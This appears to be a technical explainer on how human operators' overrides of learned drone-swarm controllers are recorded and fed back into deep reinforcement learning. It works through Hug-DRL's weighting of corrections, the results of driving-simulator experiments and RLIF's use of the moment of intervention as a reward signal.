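# Human override of learned drone swarms in cities: how operator corrections are fed back into deep reinforcement learning

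## Drone swarms, learned flight control and the operator's override

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that carry out a task together while each makes its own flight decisions. In some experimental swarms, a neural network makes those decisions after learning by trial and error, a method known as deep reinforcement learning. A person supervising such a swarm can override the network by taking control of a drone for a few seconds, steering it out of danger and handing it back. The recorded steering can also be used to train the network to fly better.

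Suppose four delivery drones are crossing a business district between office towers. A construction crew has put up a mobile crane since the morning survey, and the third drone is flying straight at its boom. An operator watching the video feed takes control, steers the drone left for five seconds until it clears the boom, and returns control to the network, which resumes the delivery.

A crane can go up after ground crews have scanned the area. On October 1, 2025, near Tolleson, Arizona, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone on a planned route about 200 feet above the ground struck the boom of a mobile crane at 09:49, according to the National Transportation Safety Board narrative in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the public record. Ground crews had scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58, and the crane went up between 07:30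 and 08:00. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) records that a second drone hit the same crane at about 09:58. Nobody was hurt. The narrative mentions neither a learned policy nor an operator taking control, so the case is evidence about the hazard but not about overrides.

### How a network learns to fly

Reinforcement learning divides a flight into short time steps. At each step the drone is in some state (its position, its speed, what surrounds it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. *Decentralized and Fault-Tolerant UAV Swarm Navigation via Single-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Iatsyshyn, Liaskovska and colleagues, 2026) represents a simulated drone's state by the direction and distance to its target, its velocity, and the directions and distances of the nearest moving and fixed obstacles. In one version the drone has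 27 possible actions, because it can accelerate forwards, backwards or not at all along each of three axes.

Their reward function sets progress thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and then 95, on the way to the target. A drone gains that many points when it passes a threshold and loses the same number if it falls back below it. On arrival it gains 300 points minus a fifth of the number of steps flown. It loses 2 points for coming within 3 metres of a fixed obstacle and 10 for touching one.

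Ten points may look cheap for hitting a crane. But a collision also ends the flight. A drone that crashes just after threshold 90 gives up the 95 points of the last threshold and, on a flight of 100 steps, another 280 for arrival. Most of the price of the crash is reward that never comes, which is why the learner works with the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

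Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *Dynamic Airspace Management for UAVs in Evolving Urban Environments*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) set γ to 0.95 for simulated drones over a Shanghai road junction. At that setting, a penalty ten steps ahead counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

The policy is the rule that turns what a drone senses into a flight command. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the expected return. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If a crane blocks the drone's path, "carry on" has a low Q-value and "turn left" has a higher one. The network's estimates of these values may be wrong, since its training may not have included cranes.

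Some methods learn only Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions, and is the only one of the two that the drone needs in flight. The critic estimates how good those actions are. Some critics estimate Q-values, while others estimate only the value of the state as a whole, which the learner then compares with what followed.

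Methods also differ in whose experience they can use. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it needs recent actions chosen by the policy itself, and old data lose their use once the policy has changed. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy. It stores each past action in a replay buffer with the state, the reward and the next state, and can train on this data regardless of who chose the action.

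During the operator's five-second override, the policy kept proposing to fly straight while the drone turned left. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference between proposed and executed actions in its model of a single simulated drone. An off-policy learner can store the executed left turn in its buffer unchanged, but an on-policy learner has to treat those five seconds specially or leave them out, because its policy did not choose the turn.

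### From one drone to a swarm

According to Iatsyshyn and colleagues, the main idea of a swarm is that it has no single decision-maker. Each drone acts on its own observations and its neighbours' behaviour, although some swarms follow a leader. The drones usually exchange positions by radio, but *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports flights of five real drones that relied on onboard laser scanners instead. Two delivery drones that each follow their own planned route would hardly count as a swarm in this sense, even if they strike the same crane nine minutes apart.

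One way to control a swarm is to have a central controller receive what every drone senses and issue every command. This makes the controller a single point of failure, and the number of combined actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of drones. With 27 actions per drone, three drones have 19,683 combined actions and ten have about 200 trillion. A joint-action learner faces the same growth because it estimates the value of the whole swarm's combined action.

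Drones can instead learn separately. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a study of mixed teams rather than drones, describes the usual arrangement, in which each independent learner has its own policy and value estimate, receives only its own observations and reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. *Two-Layer Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Joint Beamforming and Trajectory Optimization for Multi-UAV Downlink Communications* (2026) illustrates the disadvantage in a simulation where drones serve as flying radio stations. Independent learners led for the first 50,000 training steps, but drones trained with a shared critic then overtook them and settled at the highest reward of all the methods compared.

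A shared critic is a compromise between these two arrangements. During training it receives information about the whole situation, while each actor receives only what its own drone senses or gets by radio. The critic is not needed after training. Sun and colleagues give every simulated drone its own actor and train all the actors with one critic. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme with a single actor for all drones in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*. They tested it outdoors, where two real quadrotors encircled a third among physical obstacles. Their drones sensed obstacles with their own laser scanners but sent each other their positions and velocities.

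Copying one policy to every drone, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the computation needed for training low, and the policy can be trained without a swarm. Iatsyshyn and colleagues trained a single simulated drone among moving obstacles that mostly flew across its path. They then loaded the trained policy into three simulated drones, each of which treated the other two as moving obstacles. All three drones reached their targets in 52 of 100 runs with SAC and 26 of 100 with PPO. This gap can't be attributed solely to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, because the SAC version steered with continuous commands while the PPO version chose from the fixed list.

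In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with PPO in simulation and copied it to six real Crazyflie quadrotors, each weighing 47 grams. The six flew through obstacle courses in a warehouse and outdoors. Each did all its computing on board and used the positions and velocities of only its two nearest neighbours. Larger groups flew only in simulation. On a straight run through obstacles there, raising the number of drones from 8 to 24 lowered the share of drones that arrived without a collision from 97.5% to 88.2%. The share of runs in which every drone did so fell from 88% to 16%.

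The second pair of numbers matters to a supervisor. At 24 drones, an individual success rate of 88.2% means that almost three drones fail in an average run, and Chiu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to collisions. If failures were independent, only about 5% of runs would have none. In fact 16% had none, which suggests that failures cluster, as one would expect when a collision between two drones makes both fail. An operator might therefore have nothing to do for several runs and then have to rescue two drones at once.

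The way a swarm is trained also determines how many drones a correction affects. A correction is a record of the operator's actions during an override, kept for training. If all the drones carry copies of one policy, retraining on a correction from one drone changes the behaviour of every drone that receives the new copy. If the drones learn separately, the correction changes only the drone that the operator steered, unless the drones share their data.

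### What a dense city does to flight

Dense urban airspace is low-level airspace where buildings and the activity around them reduce a drone's view, the accuracy of its position estimate, and its margin for error.

Sight lines in cities are short. Sun and colleagues give the example of a street corner where a tall building hides two approaching drones from each other. If each flies at 10 metres per second and they first detect one another at 30 metres, they have 1.5 seconds to react. Radio delay takes up some of that time. By the same researchers' figures, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres during the shortest control delay of 50 milliseconds, which doesn't include the operator's reaction time.

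Buildings also block and reflect satellite signals, so a position fix can be wrong by more than the width of the gap the drone is flying through. They also channel the wind and create gusts at corners. *CrazyMARL* (2025) offers some evidence that learned control can cope with moving air. Its policy flew real Crazyflies, including a pair carrying a load on cables, in wind that averaged 3.5 metres per second, and the error in holding position rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 centimetres. But that is a gentle breeze, and the positions of the load and the teammates came from motion-capture cameras, which a street does not have.

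Other traffic adds uncertainty that planning before take-off cannot remove. Conrad and colleagues list aircraft that deviate from their filed plans, position reports that arrive late, and aircraft that never appear in the shared traffic information. The tracks their simulated drone uses may therefore be out of date or missing.

Drones in cities also endanger the people below. Sun and colleagues penalise a drone in the reward for flying towards a pedestrian at close range, but they weight this penalty at 2.5, compared with 100 for a collision. The more obvious danger is a drone falling. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reported that a delivery drone struck power lines and a residential garage in suburban Detroit. It hit a building even though suburbs have more open ground than city centres.

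Test courses reproduce only some of the conditions found in cities. In the LEARN experiments, every training obstacle stands still and runs from floor to ceiling, so the policy uses only one horizontal row of each depth sensor. Training includes nothing like a crane boom hanging over a street. If the boom lies above or below that row, the policy detects it very late or not at all, whereas a person watching the video feed would recognize the crane.

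### Targets and purposes of an override

An override is a period in which an external command replaces the policy's command. The external command may come from a remote pilot, but Conrad and colleagues also count onboard collision-avoidance systems and malicious interference as possible sources. A safeguard is an automatic mechanism that blocks or replaces a dangerous command.

*Mixed Human-UAV Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Brandizzi, Brunori and colleagues for a 2022 conference, describes two proposed ways for a person to intervene in a swarm. In one, an operator flies a single faulty drone to a safe landing while learned software computes new paths for the rest. In the other, a person in the field sends the whole group a high-level command such as "move forward" and leaves the details to the drones. The review found only one study of people and multiple drones working as a mixed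 team, and little work on human supervision when something unexpected happens.

An operator can also override a subgroup of the swarm, such as every drone whose route passes the crane. The Tolleson case supports having this option. Steering the first drone around the boom would not have helped the one that arrived nine minutes later, but an order to hold all flights on that route would have covered both without affecting other routes.

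Overriding even one drone affects its neighbours. In a system like LEARN, each drone's policy receives the positions and velocities of the two nearest drones, and was trained to fly among copies of itself. When a person steers one drone, the others have to react to movements they may not have encountered before.

Operators override drones to prevent accidents and to teach the policy. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the second use, at least on a small scale. In a simplified real-world drone example, human involvement sped up training and improved final performance. One override can serve both purposes, but they call for different timing and manoeuvres. An operator who wants to prevent an accident should act early. One who wants to teach may prefer to wait and see whether the policy recovers by itself, which is harmless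 in a simulator but reckless over a pavement. Similarly, stopping in front of a crane prevents a collision but is a poor lesson if the policy learns to hover at every obstacle. Sun and colleagues saw this problem with hovering in simulation, where a conventional solver that optimised one step at a time often chose to hover near people and tall buildings, and many of its drones got stuck.

The two jobs can be assigned to different parties. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a study of robot learning, a person remains available as the safety backstop while a second learned program decides when to step in, what corrective action to take and when to return control.

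What an override can change also depends on when it happens. During training, it changes the flight and, through the recorded data, the network. In service, after learning has stopped, the weights are fixed, so an override changes only the flight and any memory of recent steps that the policy carries into the handback, when it regains control. Conrad and colleagues observe that earlier research on learning from overrides concentrated on the training phase, and they study the service phase instead. If the four drones in the business district are in service, the operator's left turn saved the third drone but did not change the network. Another drone with the same policy on the same street will probably fly at the boom too, until the operator overrides it or an engineer retrains the network on the recording and sends the new version to the fleet.

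## How an operator's correction changes the networks that fly the drones

Suppose the four delivery drones are still in training when the operator steers the third one around the crane. The recorded left turn can then change the network as well as the flight. *Group UAV Navigation by Qualifying Human-Machine Decisions in Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for a group of drones in a simulated city. The group moves as one body, and a network maps its sensor data directly to a control signal. When an action looks dangerous, a person can take control from the network and correct the action. The researchers modified both the actor and the critic for this arrangement and tested it with groups of different sizes. They report faster training, more efficient navigation and a higher success rate, but their abstract gives no figures for these gains.

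A correction is easier to learn from when a single command steers the whole group, because there is no need to work out which drone's network to update. However, a single command can't send one drone left while the others carry on. A group steered this way is also closer to a single large aircraft than to a swarm in the usual sense.

Li, Fang and colleagues also tried using human judgement without letting anyone take the controls. In *UAV Obstacle Avoidance by Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement in Arbitrary 3D Environment* (2023), a person labelled the moments when a single simulated drone needed to avoid an obstacle. A small network learned to reproduce the labels from 2,000 groups of five steps. The reward normally penalises the drone for pointing away from its target, even when it needs to fly around a building. When the network recognised a moment that called for avoidance, the system replaced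 this penalty with a reward for heading towards a temporary target to one side of the obstacle. The person's labels therefore changed which actions were rewarded, but the person never demonstrated a better action. In 100 test flights through a simulated city, the success rate with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, rose from 85% to 94%. Part of that gain may come from the label itself, which the drone also received as an input.

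Learning from the operator's action is more complicated, and a full account of it comes from research on driving. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the equations for an algorithm called Hug-DRL, short for human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning. The final experiments were published in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (2023). The design closely resembles the one in the drone abstract, since a person can switch control at any moment and both networks learn from the correction, but this does not show that one design came from the other. Wu and colleagues trained a single simulated car, which controlled only the angle of its steering wheel.

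### From the operator's hand to the replay buffer

Hug-DRL builds on TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic method. The actor returns a single action for each state, and during training the learner adds a little random noise to it in order to try out alternatives. Call the result pₜ, the proposed action at step t, and call the operator's command hₜ. The executed action aₜ is then

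aₜ = Iₜ hₜ + (1 − Iₜ) pₜ

The switch Iₜ is 1 during an override, when the operator has full control, and 0 otherwise, when the operator has none.

In the driving simulator, the switch went to 1 when the driver turned the wheel by more than 5 degrees, and back to 0 when the wheel's angle had not changed for 0.2 seconds. A driver who held the wheel still in the middle of a turn therefore counted as having let go. Under the same rule, an operator who held a drone's control stick to the left for five seconds would lose control of the drone after a fraction of a second, with the crane still in front of it. A drone would need a clearer signal, such as a button that the operator holds down for as long as the override should last.

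After every step, the learner stores a record in the replay buffer:

(sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁, Iₜ)

Each record is the usual off-policy record with the position of the switch added. Wu and colleagues ran their simulator at 20 steps per second, so the operator's five-second override produces 100 records. None of them includes the policy's proposal to fly straight on. Training doesn't require it, because the learner can feed the stored state to the actor at any time to compute the actor's current action. That action changes as training proceeds, so a stored proposal would soon be out of date.

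*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separates a person's decision to override from the series of actions the person then takes. The record stores the decision as Iₜ and the actions as aₜ. The distinction matters when the learner uses only one of them.

A stored correction has no effect until the learner draws it from the buffer. Hug-DRL trains on random batches of 128 records, and a full training run produces up to 50,000. If 100 of those came from the crane, about one batch in four would contain one. The 2021 study on prioritised experience therefore gives human demonstrations priority in the draw. *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which too concerns a single vehicle, also uses a priority scheme, with the same switch and the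 same kind of stored record.

### What the critic learns from the left turn

The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target. In TD3 the target is

yₜ = rₜ + γ min[Q₁′(sₜ₊₁, μ′(sₜ₊₁)), Q₂′(sₜ₊₁, μ′(sₜ₊₁))]

Here μ(s) is the action that the actor returns in state s, before any noise is added. TD3 trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. The primes mark copies of the networks that change more slowly than the originals, which keeps the target steady.

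Some invented numbers show how this works at the crane. Say the first step of the left turn earns a reward of −0.02, and the two copies put the value of the next state at 1.6 and 2.0. With γ at 0.95, as in the driving experiments, the target is −0.02 + 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.5. If the critic had rated the left turn at 0.9, it was 0.6 too low. Training reduces the squared error

(yₜ − Q(sₜ, aₜ))²

and the estimate for the left turn rises towards 1.5. Nothing in the calculation depends on who chose the turn.

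The target's value for the next state is based on the action that the policy would choose there, even though the operator is still steering. The critic therefore rates a twentieth of a second of left turn followed by the policy's own flying. If the policy would turn straight back towards the crane, the first steps of the override get a low rating, even if the whole manoeuvre was sensible. The last steps get higher ratings because the drone is by then far enough to the side for even the unimproved policy to fly clear. Once the policy has learned those last steps, the ratings of the earlier ones can rise too. A long correction may therefore take effect from its end backwards, over many rounds of training.

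### Why the actor may not follow

A better critic improves the flying only if the actor changes with it. In ordinary TD3 the actor's loss is

−Q₁(sₜ, μ(sₜ))

To reduce this loss, training shifts the actor's output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. That direction depends on how the estimate varies around the actor's own action, but the correction altered the estimate around the operator's action, which may be far from the actor's.

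In a simple example, a drone's steering command runs from 0 (hard left) through 0.5 (straight on) to 1 (hard right). The actor returns 0.5, and the operator chose 0.3. After training on the correction, the critic rates 0.3 at 1.5 and 0.5 at 1.0, but it rates 0.4 at only 0.6 because a turn that slight would clip the boom. Any small change from 0.5 lowers the rating, so the actor stays at this local maximum even though the critic rates 0.3 higher.

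Wu and colleagues show this happening at one moment in one participant's session. They used HI-RL, a method that trains the critic on the human action but leaves the actor's loss unchanged. The driver's correction created a new highest point in the critic's curve, but the actor's output barely moved and was still near the old peak after the driver stopped helping. According to Wu and colleagues, this mainly happens when a settled policy is corrected. It rarely happens in training from scratch, when the critic still adapts easily.

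Their remedy is to make the actor imitate the operator directly. They add a term to its loss:

−Q₁(sₜ, μ(sₜ)) + Iₜ ω (aₜ − μ(sₜ))²

The new term is the squared distance between the operator's action and the action the actor would now take in the same state, multiplied by a weight ω. The switch Iₜ applies the term only at steps the operator overrode. Because the term does not depend on the slope of the critic's curve, it can move the actor's action across the dip at 0.4.

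The loss that Wu and colleagues print also has the executed action aₜ in its first part. Implemented literally, this would remove the critic's influence on the actor during an override, because a stored action does not change when the actor's weights do. Their gradient formula and pseudocode use μ(sₜ) there instead, so both the critic and the operator influence the actor.

### How much weight a correction gets

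The simplest choice for ω is a fixed number, but then the actor copies a clumsy correction as faithfully as a good one. Hug-DRL calculates the weight from the critic's estimates:

ω = λᵏ (max[exp(Q₁(sₜ, aₜ) − Q₁(sₜ, μ(sₜ))), 1] − 1)

The difference inside the exponential is the advantage of the operator's action, or how much higher the critic's value is for that action than for the one the actor would take. If the advantage is zero or negative, the maximum is 1 and the weight is zero. If it is positive, the weight grows exponentially with it. The factor λᵏ, with λ slightly below 1 and k counting the training episodes, reduces the influence of all corrections as training goes on.

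In one example, a crane's mast blocks the street and the operator turns the drone left. The critic's value is 1.5 for the left turn and 1.0 for flying straight on, so the advantage is 0.5. Early in training, this gives the correction a weight of exp(0.5) − 1, or about 0.65. If the operator's action is 0.3 and the actor's is 0.5, the imitation term has a slope of 2 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.26 towards the left, so the actor's action starts to shift that way.

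In the other case, only the boom hangs over the street, at a height the drone's sensors do not cover. The critic rates flying straight on at 2.0. The operator's turn now has an advantage of −0.5, and exp(−0.5) is 0.61. The formula replaces this with 1, so the weight is zero. The record still helps train the critic, but the actor does not imitate the turn.

In flight, the operator's command completely replaces the policy's, but in training it counts only as far as the critic's estimates support it. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the method less dependent on skilled operators, because the filter removes an operator's bad actions.

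The formula in the 2021 version is also ambiguous about whether each correction gets its own weight. Wu and colleagues seem to intend separate weights, since they write that the actor learns only from good human actions and refer in 2023 to a "weighting vector". Read literally, though, the formula takes the largest value of the exponential over the records in the buffer, which would give every correction the weight of the best one. The harmless-looking left turn under the boom would then also get a weight of 0.65.

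The fading factor works well when the operator helps a beginner during training and then steps back, but less well in a changing city. If λ were 0.995, a value invented for illustration, the left turn around the mast would have a weight of 0.39 after 100 episodes and 0.05 after 500. But the crane may well not go up until week ten. The factor depends on how long training has lasted, not on whether the policy has met the hazard before, so unless an engineer reset the counter, corrections for the newest hazards would get the least weight.

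The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors. Before fading, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 1.7 and an advantage of 3 gives a weight of 19. If the critic wrongly rates a poor correction 3 points above the policy's action, the actor will copy it about thirty times as strongly as the good turn around the mast.

### When the critic is wrong about the danger

The operator took over because the policy was about to fly the drone into the boom. Training had shaped the policy to follow the critic's estimates, which gave flying straight on a value of 2.0. The same critic then determines whether the operator's correction is given any weight, even though its earlier estimate did not reflect the danger.

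Whether further training fixes this depends on which of the two estimates is wrong. Sometimes the critic underrates the operator's action. At the mast, it first estimated the value of the left turn at 0.9 and of flying straight on at 1.0, so the correction had no weight. Training on the stored reward and next state then raised the estimate for the turn to 1.5. The learner recalculates the correction's weight, ω, at every update of the actor, so it rose from zero to 0.65. Wu and colleagues likewise write that a human action generally has a higher true value, but that the critic does not evaluate it correctly before fine-tuning.

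The problem is worse in the case of the boom. Suppose that flying straight on would end in a collision and has a true value of −1, while the left turn has a true value of 1.5. The critic already rates the turn correctly, so training on it changes nothing. A record of the drone hitting the boom would lower the critic's estimate of 2.0 for flying straight on, but the override prevented that collision. The estimate can still shift indirectly, because changing a network's output for one action also changes its output somewhat for similar actions, but nothing ensures that the shift will be in the right direction.

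When an operator takes control, the recorded switch marks a state in which a person thought the policy needed help. But when ω is zero, the actor's loss doesn't use this information either. An override penalty, which reduces the reward when a person takes control, would bring the information into training, though the drones might then learn to avoid the operator instead of the danger.

A fixed weight avoids the problem at the boom because the actor copies the turn regardless of the critic's estimates, but the actor also copies every mistake the operator makes. An engineer who prefers to keep the filter could log the corrections that receive zero weight and have a second person review them. If the operator stands by a correction to which the critic gives a low value, it is worth simulating further. In simulation, the engineer can let the drone fly on uncorrected and hit the boom, which supplies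 the missing record without a real crash.

Wu and colleagues' training did something similar, perhaps unintentionally. In one of their two modes, people could help in only 30 of every 100 episodes. The car drove the other 70 alone, with nobody to stop it from crashing, so the critic had plenty of chances to learn how bad a collision is. Over a real city, an operator would try to prevent every crash, so the drone's critic would get less evidence about danger than the car's did.

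Discounting also reduces the weight of early overrides. At 20 steps per second with a discount factor γ of 0.95, a collision five seconds away is 100 steps ahead and counts for 0.6% of an immediate one, while a collision one second away counts for 36%. If a collision costs one point and nothing else differs, a correction that avoids it gets a weight of at most 0.006 in the early case and 0.43 in the late one. Corrections from a careful operator who steers away early therefore count about one-seventieth as much as those from an operator who waits until the last second. Setting γ to 0.99 would largely fix this by raising the distant collision's value to 37% of an immediate one, although a longer horizon usually makes the critic harder to train.

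### What the driving experiment found

Wu and colleagues recruited 40 people aged 21 to 34 for experiments in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and three screens. The car had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane road while pedestrians crossed it. A collision ended the episode. In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers each helped train the car with three methods, without knowing which was which. The researchers also trained it ten times with plain TD3 and no human help.

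The three methods differ in how the actor learns. Hug-DRL uses the advantage-based weight. HI-RL trains only the critic on human actions. IA-RL trains the actor to imitate the driver, with a fixed weight on imitation. In the published pseudocode, the critic does not affect the actor's update in steps the driver overrides.

| Method | How the actor learns from a correction | Average reward in training | Average episode length (steps) | Average reward after fine-tuning | Success in unseen scenarios |
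|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | Imitation weighted by advantage, plus the critic | −0.649 | 93.1 | 0.92 | 100% |
| IA-RL | Imitation with a fixed weight | −0.954 | 83.2 | 0.76 | 65.3% |
| HI-RL | Only through the critic | −0.813 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 76.9% |
| Plain TD3 | No corrections | −1.139 | 44.3 | Not included | 84.6% |

Hug-DRL came first on every measure. When trained from scratch, it took 171 episodes to reach the reward at which IA-RL levelled off. Its average reward also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.036, compared with more than 0.4 for each of the others. Longer episodes are better here, because a short one usually means an early crash.

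The order of the other two methods, IA-RL and HI-RL, is much less certain. In their discussion, Wu and colleagues rank IA-RL second and HI-RL last, which they attribute to IA-RL training the actor to imitate the driver. The episode lengths fit that ranking, but the average rewards reverse it. In the 2021 version, IA-RL also had the better reward (−0.550 against −0.586), which may be where the ranking came from. The results varied too widely to show whether, in training from scratch, imitation with a fixed weight is better or worse than no imitation. Both methods also applied an override penalty, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the actor's loss.

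The fine-tuning test is closer to an operator correcting a drone that can already fly. Fifteen new participants helped a trained policy for ten episodes, and then the car drove twenty more alone while training continued. During the first ten episodes, all three methods scored between 1.02 and 1.06, as expected with a person helping to drive, because that help can hide a policy's weaknesses. After the participants stopped helping, the average score was 0.92 for Hug-DRL, 0.76 for IA-RL and 0.19 for HI-RL.

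The drop in HI-RL is what one would expect if the critic had learned from the corrections and the actor had not, and it is the study's best evidence for adding an imitation term. The evidence for the advantage-based weight is weaker, because the gap of 0.16 between Hug-DRL and IA-RL is smaller than the standard deviation of either (0.35 and 0.50). The fine-tuning also took place in the scenario where the policy first trained, so the critic had already had a chance to learn about the dangers there. The test therefore does not show what happens with a hazard like the boom, which is new to the critic as well.

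After training, Wu and colleagues tested the policies in new surroundings. They changed the positions and speeds of the other vehicles, removed all traffic in one scenario, and added motorcycles and a bus in another. Hug-DRL completed every test. Both other methods with human help did worse than plain TD3, which had none. The researchers suggest that some undesirable human actions had disturbed the training data. All the published percentages are multiples of one twenty-sixth, so each method probably had 26 runs, which would make the difference between plain TD3 and HI-RL two failures. Even so, the result suggests that corrections can raise a policy's score in training but leave it no better, or worse, in places it has not seen.

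The experiment also examined how much help the learner needed. With continuous guidance, people watched every episode and steered for 25.0% of all steps. With intermittent guidance, they could take part in only 30 of every 100 episodes, with the screens dark in between, and steered for 14.9% of all steps, which implies that they steered for about half the time in the episodes they could join. The final rewards reached the same level in both modes. In the steps without human help, the average reward was −0.26 with continuous guidance and −0.42 with intermittent guidance, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that the extra supervision made no difference. Intermittent guidance more clearly reduced the participants' workload, which they rated at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for continuous guidance,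 according to the 2021 version.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the method does not require special skill from the operator. Ten people without a practice session, half of whom had no driving licence, trained the car to an average reward of −0.48, compared with −0.21 for the practised group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), but a gap of that size between two groups of ten does not prove that practice is unnecessary. The unpractised group still produced better policies than plain TD3, which supports the more modest claim that imperfect help can be better than none. Because the test concerns people who steer badly, it does not show what happens when the person steers well and the critic is wrong.

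### From one steering angle to several drones

A drone's action has more parts than a car's steering angle. Li, Fang and colleagues used human labels to train a single drone that received three accelerations at every step, one for each axis. The imitation term extends to three numbers by summing the squared differences. But an operator who pushes the stick left may leave the height control alone, and the record then contains a left turn with no climb. The actor would learn to imitate both the turn and the lack of climb, although the operator had no opinion about the climb. One solution is to apply the imitation term only to the controls the operator moved.

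The weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. Wu and colleagues deducted one point for a failure, before weighting the parts of the reward, so advantages of around 0.5 are plausible. Iatsyshyn and colleagues gave their simulated drone up to 300 points for arriving. At that scale, a correction could easily have an advantage of 50, and its weight would be about 5 × 10²¹. The actor would copy that one correction and lose everything else it had learned. An engineer would have to shrink the rewards or cap the weight before using the formula.

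With several drones, a critic that rates their combined action can give a good correction zero weight because of something another drone did. If the operator turns the third of four drones, the turn may add 0.5 to the critic's estimate while a random exploratory move by the first drone subtracts 0.6. The combined advantage is then −0.1, so the correction gets zero weight. The learner could avoid this by changing only the third drone's action in the comparison and keeping the other three as they were flown. It would also need a separate switch for each drone, so that the imitation term applied only to the third.

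Separate switches would still not record how an override affects the other drones. When the operator makes the third drone swerve, the second may have to brake. Because the braking came from the policy, the second drone's switch is recorded as 0, as in ordinary flight, even though the operator caused the situation. If all the drones share one actor, they may learn from a fair number of these situations with nothing in the data to show that an override caused them.

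The driving simulator was also easier to learn in than a real street would be. The car received a picture in which the simulator had already sorted the objects into categories, so it never had to recognise a crane in the glare. The steering commands did not travel over a radio link. The shortest control delay that Sun and colleagues give for drones is 50 milliseconds, which is one step at 20 steps per second, and a record that ignores this delay would pair the operator's command with the wrong state. The car's episodes were also short. If each step was one tick of the simulator, the average Hug-DRL episode lasted less than five seconds, about as long as the override at the crane.

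Some evidence on learning from overrides comes from real flight, though with one drone. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018), one of the works from which Wu and colleagues derived IA-RL, trained networks to turn a drone's sensor readings into control signals and tested them in simulation and in reality. It reports that learning from overrides substantially reduced how often a person had to step in. This makes it plausible that the third drone could learn from the operator's turn, but it does not show whether or how the other three should learn from it.

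## Other ways to learn from an override

Hug-DRL learns from the action the operator chose. An override also shows that the operator disliked what was about to happen, and long stretches without one suggest that the flying was acceptable during those times. Other methods learn from these signals, and some of them need no reward function.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from robot arms and simulated cars, and one study used a single simulated drone. One flight is enough to compare them. Suppose the third drone flies for 30 seconds at 20 steps per second, which gives 600 records. The policy flies the first 300 steps and ends up heading straight for the boom. The operator then steers left for 100 steps until the drone is clear, and the policy flies the last 200 steps to the customer.

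### The moment the operator steps in

It is often easier to see that a drone is about to hit something than to fly it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, built a method on this observation. RLIF stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. It drops the usual reward for doing the task and uses only this one:

rₜ = −1 if the operator takes control at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise

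In the example, step 300 gets a reward of −1 and the other 599 steps get 0. An ordinary off-policy learner then trains on all 600 records. These records include the operator's left turn, but the method does not make the policy imitate it.

The critic carries the penalty back to earlier steps. If the policy keeps flying straight and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the value of flying on is −1 at step 300, −0.95 at step 299 and −0.36 at step 280, one second before the override. The drone can therefore improve its return by turning earlier than the operator did. RLIF treats the override itself as the bad outcome, which gives its critic the evidence of danger that Hug-DRL's critic lacked at the boom.

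The operator then has to time overrides well, because the learner gets no other feedback. If nobody overrides a drone that keeps hovering in front of the crane, hovering earns a return of zero, the highest possible.

Luo, Dong and colleagues also compared RLIF in theory with DAgger, a family of methods that train a policy to imitate an expert. Let V* be the return of the best possible policy and V_fly the return of the operator's own flying. V_judge is the return of the policy that the operator has in mind when judging the drone. Under certain assumptions about when the operator steps in, RLIF's policy falls short of the best one by at most

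min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_fly) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the drone's action must be before the operator reacts, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the operator's choices. For DAgger, the first part is V* − V_fly. Suppose the best policy earns 100 points, the operator's own flying earns 40, and the standard the operator uses to judge flying is worth 90. The first part is then 10 points for RLIF and 60 for DAgger. The second part may be large for both, since a γ of 0.95 multiplies δε by 20.

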